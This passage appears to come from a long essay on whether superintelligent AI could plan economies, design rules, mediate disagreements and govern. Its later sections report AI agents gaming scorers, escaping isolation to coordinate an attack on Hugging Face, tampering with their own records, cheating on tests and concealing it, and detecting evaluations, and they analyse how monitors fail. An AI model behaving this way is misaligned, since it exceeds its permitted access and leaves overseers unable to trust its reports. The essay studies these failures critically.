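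Prediction is even more limited in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow rapidly. If an error doubles every two days, halving the initial error gains a forecaster only two more days of useful forecasts, and measuring a thousand times more accurately gains about twenty. Better measurement helps even less with the atmosphere, because its smallest errors grow fastest, and meteorologists generally put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks. Charles's move to the basement was a small change with a large effect, and a planner who had to foresee many such changes in sequence would face much the same difficulty, although nobody has shown that human lives are chaotic in the mathematical sense.

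People also react to forecasts, which causes a different problem. Imagine a walk-in clinic that publishes the number of patients it expects each day. If it published nothing, 210 would come, and every ten patients in the forecast persuade four people to stay away:

patients who come = 210 − 0.4 × forecast

When people react to a public forecast, predicting 210 patients can bring in only 126, while predicting 150 brings in exactly 150. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can often account for these reactions and still come true. A superintelligence that knew how people respond could find such forecasts better than anyone.

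A bank is a harder case because a trusted AI can decide what happens to it by choosing which forecast to publish. If the AI announces that the bank is safe, customers leave their money in it and it survives. If the AI announces that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Either forecast would come true, so the AI can't choose between them on accuracy.

### Could a superhuman system find what people miss?

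One could object that these results come from ordinary models, and that a superintelligence would notice signals nobody had thought to look for. Some evidence supports this. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. A language model's predictions from these essays compared well with those from genetic data and expert judgement. Ordinary survey analysis would have made little use of the essays. Cantrell and colleagues also left the newest methods out of their tests, including models already trained on many other tables of data.

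*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the best score in a contest can be treated as the limit of what anyone could predict only if the models are diverse, the dataset is large, and the data include the relevant facts. The Fragile Families data don't meet the last condition, because they don't include Lola's neighbour.

The Dutch contest tested the reply more directly. One team fine-tuned a language model on life histories written out as text, and another trained a transformer on sequences of life events. Both scored 0.57, slightly below an older method that combines many decision trees. Today's models are much better than these, which date from 2024, but all five of the best register models missed the same 21 per cent of the people who had a child. This suggests that the data lacked the information needed to predict those births. If so, a superintelligence would need other data,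 such as private messages, medical records or a weekly conversation with every citizen. It would then probably predict births better, but people would have to accept being watched much more closely.

Governments don't always need accurate predictions, however. A judge who decides on bail has to guess whether the accused will come back to court, and judges guess badly too. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors that replacing judges with a machine learning model could cut the number of people in jail before trial by 40 per cent with no increase in crime. This is the best argument for using AI predictions in government, although the estimate comes from past cases rather than an experiment. The gain doesn't depend on superintelligence, and Salganik and colleagues recommend that officials first check whether a simple formula would do nearly as well.

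### Designing rules

Someone who sets a tax rate needs to know how millions of people will respond on average, not what will happen to any one person. Most individual luck cancels out in an average, so AI could be good at designing rules even if it stayed poor at predicting single lives.

The AI Economist, a project that Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce began publishing in 2020, tried this in a simulated world. AI workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. Another AI set a tax rate for each of seven income brackets and shared the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learned to earn as much as they could under the current taxes, while the tax-setter learned from how they responded. It tried to maximise

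equality × productivity

where equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. Compared with no taxes at all, the AI's schedule raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent, which made the product about 31 per cent higher. It also beat a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez by 16 per cent. It did so even though the workers had learned to dodge taxes by alternating between high and low incomes.

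When the researchers had people play a simplified version of the game, an AI-designed schedule did about as well as Saez's formula on the same measure. The advantage mostly disappeared with human players, who, unlike the simulated workers, hadn't spent millions of rounds learning to respond to taxes. The main simulated economy had four workers and no children, pensions, offshore accounts or elections. The researchers also had to decide that equality and productivity should be multiplied together, which is the kind of choice political parties disagree about.

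Raphael Koster and colleagues at Google DeepMind used people's votes to make that choice in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). In their game, four players receive unequal amounts of money and decide how much to put into a common fund. The fund then grows, and the question is how to share it out. Suppose one player has ten coins and puts in five, while the three others have four each and put in all four. The fund grows by 60 per cent, from 17 coins to 27.2.

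| Rule for sharing the fund | Rich player ends with | Each poorer player ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins put in | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own money put in | 8.9 | 7.8 |

The researchers first trained simulated players to behave and vote like real ones, then trained an AI to design a rule those players would vote for. Its rule resembled the one in the last row, but gave almost nothing back to players who put in less than about half of their money. Real players then tried the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted for one of them. The AI's rule won about two thirds of the votes against equal shares, about 60 per cent against the rule based on coins, and a little under 60 per cent against the rule it most resembled. It also beat rules that human referees had applied.

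This experiment is better evidence than the tax simulation because real people judged the outcome after living under both rules, which voters in a national election can seldom do. But the players were strangers sharing small sums for a few minutes. A real tax system lasts for decades, and the people who lose from it hire accountants, move abroad or start a political party. A rule that wins votes can also treat a minority badly, and in this game that minority might be the one rich player, who was outnumbered by three poorer ones. Koster and colleagues wrote that they were not proposing government by AI.

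In both projects, AI adds a very fast search through possible rules to rule design. The results are only as good as the simulation of how people behave. Past behaviour is a reasonable guide for a small change to an existing tax, but there is no such record for a rule that no country has tried. Even a superintelligence would have to test that rule on real people and wait for the results.

### Settling disagreements

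Many public decisions are hard because people want different things, and more facts wouldn't change that. Google DeepMind built the "Habermas Machine" to help groups find common ground. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts many group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predicted rankings as votes in a ranked-choice election. Members rank the leading statements and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticism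 to write new statements.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups and made one member of each the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The human mediators were amateurs who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result doesn't show how the machine would do against a professional. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', but no fairer to the different opinions.

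The effect on the groups is more impressive than the 56 per cent. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side of a question rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement didn't change when people read one another's opinions without a mediator. The machine's statements also didn't just reflect the majority's views. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. The researchers later ran the process with 200 people representative of the British population and saw a similar rise in agreement, although nobody changed their view on Brexit.

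*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) offers partial support from a different setting. In its experiment, AI mediators calmed people in a dispute significantly better than human mediators did. There was only marginal evidence that the AI mediators also helped people find deals that were better for both sides. Here too, the human mediators were novices.

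Other results are less encouraging. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 groups in South Korea, each with three senior members and one junior. In some groups the junior could send objections privately to an AI, which reworded them, mixed them with its own and posted them. The seniors tended to dismiss these messages because a machine had written them, and the juniors were less satisfied and felt less safe speaking up. When the AI only posted counterarguments of its own, the mood of the group improved. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. If the sceptics stay away, the remaining participants may agree more easily but represent the public less well.

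Some critics think the machine is designed for the wrong goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas himself never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason things out together. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should strengthen the relations between citizens. In the 2024 paper, Tessler and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that a group statement can record a disagreement fairly instead of hiding it. They also concede that their method loses what people gain from meeting in person.

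The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, drafts statements that people with different views can endorse. This helps a great deal when they have misunderstood one another, but less when they understand one another perfectly and their interests conflict. For example, if a town has to close one of its two maternity wards, a mediator might find a statement that nine out of ten residents endorse, perhaps that safety comes first and that nobody should have to travel too far, but the town would still have to decide which ward to close.

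The technology could still make public consultation much faster. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the example of American kidney transplants, where patients, doctors and the public took twenty years to work out a fairer way to allocate kidneys. An AI could summarise thousands of opinions in an afternoon. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that deliberation would still take time because people have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. That would save time, but views within the Habermas Machine's groups seem to have converged because members read and answered the statements themselves.

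### What happened when governments used AI

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the most notorious case of an algorithm in a welfare system. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be wrong. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk factor. Applications with high scores went to an official, who was not told why the score was high.

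The law then made small mistakes ruinous. If a family received 9,000 euros and could not prove that it had paid the last 200 euros of its own share of the costs, the tax authority could demand the whole 9,000 back. Parents who complained often couldn't find out what they had done wrong. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least 30,000 euros, and was still processing the claims.

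The risk model was bad, and a better one might not have singled out foreigners. But under the same law, a perfect model that found every family with a mistake in its paperwork, and no others, would have ruined more families, and faster. Most of the harm came from the repayment rule and the lack of a working appeal, and a more intelligent risk model would not have fixed either.

Albania went further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama made a chatbot called Diella a minister, with the task of keeping corruption out of public contracts. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) explains that the state's information technology agency built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. A year later, the agency was under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders, according to *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA*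 (ABC Color, 2026). *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls the minister a smokescreen for embezzlement. *Rama* (Zëri, 2026) reports that the prime minister defended Diella at the United Nations in late September as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

The allegations concern the people who ran the agency and are not evidence that AI judges bids badly. They show a weakness that more capable AI would share, because whoever maintains the software can change the information it receives, and whoever writes the terms of a tender can fit them to a favoured company before any AI compares the bids. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the state's decisions. That question remains open because an AI minister cannot resign or go to prison.

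Measured benefits are easier to find where the task is narrow. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and reported that it saved them 26 minutes a day, though people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The Department for Business and Trade also evaluated Copilot and found no evidence that the department had become more productive.

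A trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden provides much stronger evidence. The trial, which Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan first, then two radiologists read those with high scores and one read the rest. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. Follow-up results in January 2026 showed that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group, against 1.76 in the other. That difference could be chance, but the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers.

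The Dutch risk model and the Swedish software both sort people by a score, and both sometimes flag the wrong person. A Swedish woman whose scan looks suspicious goes back for further tests, which usually show within weeks whether the alarm was false. The Dutch parents had no such tests, and some waited more than ten years for the state to admit its mistake.

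## Whether the AI would pursue the right goals, and who could check

Dutch officials at least knew which rule their software was helping them enforce. An AI with broader authority would make thousands of choices that no rule covers, so people would need to know its goals, which they couldn't infer from its skill at management. Suppose a clerk in the small planned economy of bicycles and stoves enters the value of a thousand stoves as 2 instead of 4. The plan with the highest calculated value is then to make 4,000 bicycles and no stoves. A faster computer would find this plan sooner but would not catch the mistake, because the calculation has no data on whether people will be cold.

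Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Some philosophers reply that a wise enough mind would see what is worth pursuing. Perhaps it would, but a system can recognise that an action is wrong and take it anyway. Current AI agents have done something close to this.

### Goals that people state badly

People give an AI a broad goal because listing the right action for every situation would take too long. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, compares this to asking a mechanic to fix a strange noise in a car. The mechanic could stop the noise by removing the engine, but he knows the customer wants to drive home. An AI that pursues the literal request may not consider such unstated wishes.

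In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points instead of finishing the race. The boat circled in a lagoon and kept hitting the same targets, while catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

Today's language models interpret requests much more accurately than AI systems did ten years ago, so a badly worded request is less dangerous. If a hospital board asked for shorter waiting times, a model wouldn't interpret that as permission to turn patients away. But companies also train these models with rewards, which come from formulas or other models' scores, and a mistake in those rewards can affect how a model handles every later request.

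### Targets that stop measuring what people want

A measure can also work well at first and fail later. An emergency department might have one doctor and six patients who arrive together. Two are seriously ill and need an hour each, and four have minor injuries and need ten minutes each. The board tells an AI to reduce the average wait, which is a reasonable proxy for good care.

| What the AI does | Average recorded wait | Waits of the two seriously ill patients |
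|---|---|---|
| Starting point: serious cases first | 100 minutes | 0 and 60 minutes |
| Cuts paperwork, so every treatment takes a fifth less time | 80 minutes | 0 and 48 minutes |
| Also puts the quickest cases first | 27 minutes | 32 and 80 minutes |
| Also sends the seriously ill to another hospital | 12 minutes | not recorded |

Cutting paperwork helps nearly everyone. Putting the quickest cases first lowers the average wait much more, but the sickest patients wait longer and the doctor treats nobody any faster. Sending those patients away lowers the average most, because people who never enter the building have no recorded wait. Only the first 20 of the 88 minutes the AI has taken off the average came from better care.

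English hospitals did similar things in the early 2000s. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes an eye hospital that met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost vision as a result.

Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart: once people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four types, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The hospital could suffer from all of them:

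- Regressional: the ward with the shortest waits was partly lucky, so copying its methods disappoints.
- Extremal: cutting waits from six hours to one improves health, but cutting them from ten minutes to two means that doctors are rushing.
- Causal: good hospitals have short waits because they have enough nurses, and forcing waits down doesn't add any nurses.
- Adversarial: staff or software whose reward depends on the figure look for ways to change it.

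A superintelligent manager should make fewer regressional and causal mistakes, since these come from poor statistics. Extremal and adversarial failures could get worse, because a more capable system can search further from familiar cases and find more ways to change the figure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains the same problem in AI training. At first, answers that score higher are also better. Strong optimisation then leads the model to unusual answers that were rare in the data used to build the scoring system, and the scores for these answers depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

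Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2023 by optimising language models harder and harder against an imitation of human judgement. For one method of optimisation, their results fitted the curve

true score = d · (α − β · d)

where d measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its original behaviour, α (alpha) is the early gain, and β (beta) is how fast the proxy breaks down. If α is 2 and β is 0.5, the true score rises to 2 at d = 2, falls back to 0 at d = 4 and then becomes negative. With a better proxy, for which β is 0.25, the true score peaks at 4 instead of 2, but it still falls afterwards. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, the "true" score in this experiment came from another model that stood in for people, so the exact curve may not apply to real human judgement.

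Sometimes the true score doesn't rise even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose training rewarded surface features of its answers. The proxy score climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the score for correct answers stayed near zero. To stop training before the true score declines, or to abandon a useless proxy, a developer has to measure the true score separately, which for a hospital means checking whether patients are getting better.

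### Goals that a system learns by accident

An AI can fail to learn a goal even when the goal is stated perfectly. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the AI often ran past the coin and on to the end. The reward was correct, but running to the right had always earned it during training, so the AI learned to do that.

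If two goals lead to the same good behaviour in training, supervisors can't tell from that behaviour which one an AI has learned. Suppose an AI trains in hospitals where patients go home once they recover. It could learn to aim for recovery or for empty beds. Its supervisors would notice the difference only when the AI moved to a hospital where patients also leave because they can't pay.

Researchers call a badly stated goal a failure of outer alignment and a wrongly learned goal a failure of inner alignment. Testing a system in more varied situations helps with inner alignment, and would have exposed the mistake in CoinRun immediately. It helps less with an advanced AI that understands what its trainers are looking for, because, as Thompson notes, such a system could have strong reasons to hide its goals until training is over.

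### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, using an automated scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

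Their main motive seems to have been a passing score. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, which they could pass only by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They also believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, and spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had apparently never built.

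Hundreds of the agents also divided up the work and shared what they learned. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents the investigators picked at random had worked on something that came from it, directly or through others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. The group prioritised getting the scorer to accept a task over completing it properly.

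Agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway, so understanding better what people want would not have been enough to stop them. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They tampered with records of their own actions mostly to get past the scorer. That is somewhat reassuring about their intentions, but false records mislead a human supervisor whatever their purpose.

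One unreleased model, which OpenAI calls highly persistent, was responsible for most of the activity, and other models might have behaved better. An impossible task also creates an unusually strong incentive to cheat. But a hospital board that demands shorter waits than its staff can deliver would give an AI manager an impossible task. Hospital regulations offer further opportunities to cheat. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) finds that models trained with rewards in regulated settings can exploit gaps in the rules without being told to.

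### Checking a manager who knows more than the board

If an AI is a far better manager than the members of the board overseeing it, they can't check its decisions by working out each one themselves. They can ask the AI to explain, but its explanations then become their main source of information about it.

AI companies may be the first to face this problem on a large scale. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how OpenAI and Anthropic intend to have AI do most of their research, while people read the results, review AI-written reports and try to check that the AIs are still on task. She argues that there isn't enough human attention to monitor all the AIs the companies hope to use. She imagines a head of research who receives each new report before finishing the last one. This person's only evidence that the AIs did two years of work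 in two weeks is a summary by another AI, which nobody is sure they can trust.

Piper is forecasting a problem with systems that don't exist yet. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its current agents still fail at many short research tasks. But the problem comes from the companies' own plans, so it would arise if those plans succeeded.

The number of decisions an AI makes is a smaller obstacle to checking it than it seems. Suppose a hospital's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, 20 of them harmful, and an inspector examines 50 at random. The inspector has about a 10 per cent chance of examining a harmful decision on any given day, but a 95 per cent chance of examining at least one over a month. If the inspector recognises only one in ten of the harmful decisions examined, however, the chance of finding any in that month falls to 26 per cent. Random inspection is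 also little use against a single disastrous decision, because the inspector would have a 0.5 per cent chance of examining it.

People can partly make up for this by reading the reasoning that language models write out before they act. METR's investigators learned the agents' motives in July largely this way. But in December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, without any written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student at most about 6 minutes. OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, although they call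 their two measures imperfect.

### Where checking works

Optimists can point to measured improvements in behaviour. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five leading models in an AISI test had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. By December, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). This suggests that companies can reduce cheating once they know how to detect it.

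Detection is less reliable when a model knows it is being tested. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI finds that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and a model that notices may give the answers evaluators expect. Cheating can also increase in total even as its rate falls, because AI is used more. If AI cheats a tenth as often but does a hundred times as many tasks, there will be ten times as many cases.

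Some work is much easier to check than to do. Drawing up a rota for 300 nurses is hard, but anyone can confirm that it fills every shift and gives everyone enough rest. Even an economic plan can be easy to check. In the bicycle and stove economy with the correct values, the planner's plan is worth 13, and both products break even at its shadow prices of 2.5 for labour and 0.5 for energy. No plan can therefore be worth more than all the labour and energy available, which is

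4 × 2.5 + 6 × 0.5 = 13

The board knows that no better plan exists, even if it doesn't know how the planner found this one. The check works just as well on a superintelligence, but it can't show that the planner started from true figures.

Computers can check proofs too long for anyone to read, as they did for the four colour theorem. A hospital could require an AI to prove that its software for a drug pump never exceeds the maximum dose. If someone had entered the wrong maximum, the proof would still pass. A board that relied on proofs would still have to state its goals correctly, and nobody knows how to write "this hospital looks after its patients well" as a theorem.

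When nobody can check work in these ways, companies can have AI systems review one another. AISI says it is typical to use one leading AI agent to monitor another. AI reviewers can read far more than human staff. METR's investigators, for example, relied heavily on AI to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, but call these assistants "often-unreliable".

Extra reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If three independent reviewers each miss 10 per cent of harmful decisions, together they miss only 0.1 per cent, but three copies of the same reviewer that overlook the same decisions still miss 10 per cent. A hospital could reduce the number of shared mistakes by using reviewers from several developers and rewarding them for each fault they prove.

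Even varied reviewers need evidence. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when an AI's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also acknowledges that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

So with these checks, a board could delegate the nursing rota to the AI with some confidence, provided that competition didn't push the board to drop the checks. They would help much less if the AI decided which ward to close, because the board would have no independent way to tell whether a persuasively explained decision was wise.

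### Whether a selfish superintelligence might let people prosper

Thompson, an economist, argues that people might do tolerably well even if all these checks failed. He assumes a superintelligence that places no value on human welfare and wants to make paperclips, which require zinc that people own. If a government can punish theft, and punishing it costs people less than the theft would, the AI buys the zinc instead of stealing it.

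He then supposes the AI is too strong for any government to punish. If it has rivals, it takes only part of people's zinc, because they would otherwise move their production to a rival's territory. If it has no rivals, it still benefits when people remain productive. A dictator who expects to rule for decades has a similar reason to tax farmers instead of taking everything they have.

Let S be what the AI gains in the first year by stealing everything, s what it can steal in each later year from people with little reason to work, and T what it gains each year by taxing them. It prefers to tax if

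δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

where δ (delta) is how much it values next year's gains relative to this year's. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, δ has to be at least 0.67. An AI that valued next year's zinc at 70 per cent of this year's would therefore choose to tax. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He also warns that training AI to care only about the short term, which some researchers suggest as a safety measure, could make theft more attractive.

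In his bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to survive unless the AI pays them in advance. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has produced, so it pays if it is patient enough and values the zinc enough.

The argument depends on human work remaining valuable to the AI. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage. Even if an AI were better than people at producing zinc, it could gain by leaving that work to them and using its computing power for things only it can do. But people also use land, energy and materials. Suppose the AI could take these and run machines that produced 60 a year. Stealing would then bring 100 in the first year and 60 in every later year, compared with 40 a year from a tax. The AI's patience would no longer protect people, because a patient AI would care more about the extra 20 a year.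 Threatening to stop work would not help them either, since the AI could do without their output.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to cause less harm. They would need something the AI wanted and a way to make the agreement hold, and they might have neither if the AI needed nothing from them.

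The protection people would get from AIs competing for them is also uncertain, because the AIs could collude instead, and AI agents have already formed cartels in business simulations. The model also treats humanity as a single producer, so it overlooks that a ruler living off taxes has a reason to keep workers healthy but no reason to care for people who will never be able to work. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, but argues that a patient owner would provide food, education and healthcare where these increased output.

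His argument gives some reason to doubt that a misaligned superintelligence would necessarily destroy humanity, but little support for putting one in charge. In his model, people do best when they can still punish the AI, and a handover would take that power away.

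## Whether better decisions would give AI a right to govern

Suppose engineers had solved these problems, so that an AI ran hospitals, budgets and courts better than any ministry, had the same goals as people, and nobody doubted either fact. Whether it should hold authority would still depend on legitimacy, just as even the best surgeon needs the patient's permission to operate.

### The state as a service provider

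Scott Alexander made the best-known case for handing government over to AI in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. He treats government as a service that AI may automate like any other. People want safe streets and fair courts, and on this view they have no more reason to insist on human officials than on human lift operators.

Alexander describes five forms of AI rule, which Parekh lists from weakest to strongest. Their names come from familiar political ideas, which suggest what each form would involve.

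- **Kemalist AI.** The Turkish army saw itself as the guardian of the republic that Kemal Atatürk founded. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and later returned power to civilians. An AI in this role would leave politics to people unless they threatened the constitution.
- **President Claude.** An AI would run the executive, presumably under laws that people had made.
- **Parliament of Angels.** Many benevolent AIs would share power and settle questions among themselves.
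- **Night Watchman.** In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does nothing else. An AI version would need enough force to stop anyone from starting a war, but would otherwise leave people alone.
- **God.** One AI would direct everything.

The order seems to reflect how hard the AI would be to overrule rather than how much it would do, since a night watchman does less than a president. President Claude could be a form of delegation if voters could dismiss it at the next election, while God would be a complete handover of power.

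Teslo reads Alexander as favouring God, provided people are satisfied that the AI is fully aligned. Alexander would then let it choose humanity's direction, and suggests the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit". Presumably he thinks any narrower instruction would replace the AI's judgement with the worse judgement of whoever wrote it.

The comparison between government and services, like the one with self-driving cars, leaves out that governments also choose the goals. It is a good argument for letting AI carry out goals that people have chosen, but a poor argument for letting AI choose them.

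### Raz on when to obey

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz worked out a more careful version in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He begins with reasons people already have, such as a patient's reason to take a safe dose. According to his "normal justification thesis", the usual way to show that a party has authority over a person is to show that she would follow her own reasons better by treating its instructions as binding than by deciding for herself. The instructions should also be based on those reasons, so a ruler who gives orders for his own benefit fails the test.

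Raz adds that an instruction should replace a person's own judgement instead of being one more thing to weigh. Simple arithmetic supports this, though it sounds servile. Suppose a patient choosing between two treatments picks the better one 70 per cent of the time, an AI picks it 95 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in 32 per cent of cases, and the AI is right in 89 per cent of those.

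| What the patient does | How often she gets the better treatment |
|---|---|
| Relies on her own judgement | 70% |
| Overrules the AI in half of their disagreements, at random | 82.5% |
| Always follows the AI | 95% |

Overruling the AI would help a person only if she could tell when they disagreed because the AI was wrong, and the more capable the AI is than her, the less likely she is to be able to tell.

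On Raz's account, an AI that was capable and aligned could therefore have more authority than any government has had. Raz thought that a government's authority varies from person to person. An expert pharmacologist may not have to obey the government on drug safety, because she knows more about it than the government does. Nobody would have that kind of exemption from a superintelligence, because it would know more than any human expert.

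But Raz also held that in some matters, such as whom to marry, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. A nation might think the same about whether to merge with its neighbour. In Raz's theory, authority also lasts only while it serves people well, so the theory can justify a great deal of obedience to an AI but not permanent power. If the AI's judgement declined, people would no longer have a duty to obey it, but under Alexander's strongest form they would still have no way to stop it.

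### Estlund: being right does not make anyone the boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund objects to rule by experts: "You might be right, but who made you boss?" A doctor who sees a stranger eating food that endangers his heart knows better than he does, but she has no right to order him to stop. Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. He thinks political authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that no group of experts has one. Educated people may know more economics, for example, but others can reasonably suspect them of sharing biases that nobody has yet identified.

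Defenders of AI rule can answer that Estlund mainly worries about placing some citizens above others. An AI ruler would be above everyone equally, so a cleaner would lose no standing relative to a professor.

They can also use one of Estlund's own arguments. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a plane crash, orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured. Estlund concludes that she has authority over the passenger even if he refuses to accept it, because refusing would be wrong. If an AI could stop a pandemic only with everyone's cooperation, refusing to cooperate might be wrong in the same way.

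This is a good reply for emergencies, but the attendant's authority covers only helping the injured until the ambulances arrive. It gives her no say in where the passengers live afterwards. The AI also isn't above everyone equally, because a particular company will have trained it. Even an AI that serves people well has to rank their interests, and citizens could reasonably suspect that its ranking reflects the views of the few thousand people who built it.

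### Pettit: a kind master is still a master

Philip Pettit's objection applies even if everyone agrees about the AI's values. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes, but only because the master allows it. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree, and that freedom means not being exposed to another's uncontrolled power to interfere. He calls such exposure domination. On this view, even a godlike AI that loved humanity would dominate people if they could not control its power to interfere.

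It is also possible to interfere with people without dominating them. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit describes someone who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard, asking him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When the friend refuses to return it tonight, he interferes, but on terms the drinker set and can end. If the friend could keep the key for ever, he would dominate the drinker, however wisely he used it. An AI president that voters could remove might likewise govern without dominating them.

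One reply is that an AI, unlike a slaveholder, might not be free to change its mind. A kind slaveholder can wake up in a bad mood or sell the slave to pay a debt. If engineers had fixed the AI's values and could prove it, depending on the AI would be more like depending on a law of nature than on another person's mood.

Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) makes the more general reply that in any society, a large enough group of citizens could band together and oppress the rest, and no constitution could stop them. So everyone already depends on other people's goodwill. If that goodwill is enough protection among citizens, it is hard to see why an AI's goodwill should not also count as protection.

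Simpson shows that nobody can be completely free from domination, but how much they are dominated still matters. Citizens who wanted to oppress their neighbours would have to organise millions of people, many of whom would object, while a godlike AI would only have to decide to do it. Making its values permanent would remove that danger but create another, because people change their minds about what is right. An AI permanently aligned with the moral views of 1800 would have enforced slavery in much of the world.

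### Danaher: decisions that people cannot follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argues that government by algorithm can lack legitimacy even if it makes better decisions. He holds that people who live under a public decision should be able to understand how it was reached and take part in reaching it. As algorithms become more complex, fewer people can do either. His argument would apply even to an algorithm that anyone could inspect, so he sets aside the more familiar complaint that governments collect data in secret. He doubts that societies can solve the problem by resisting such systems or by adapting to them, at least without giving up other things they value.

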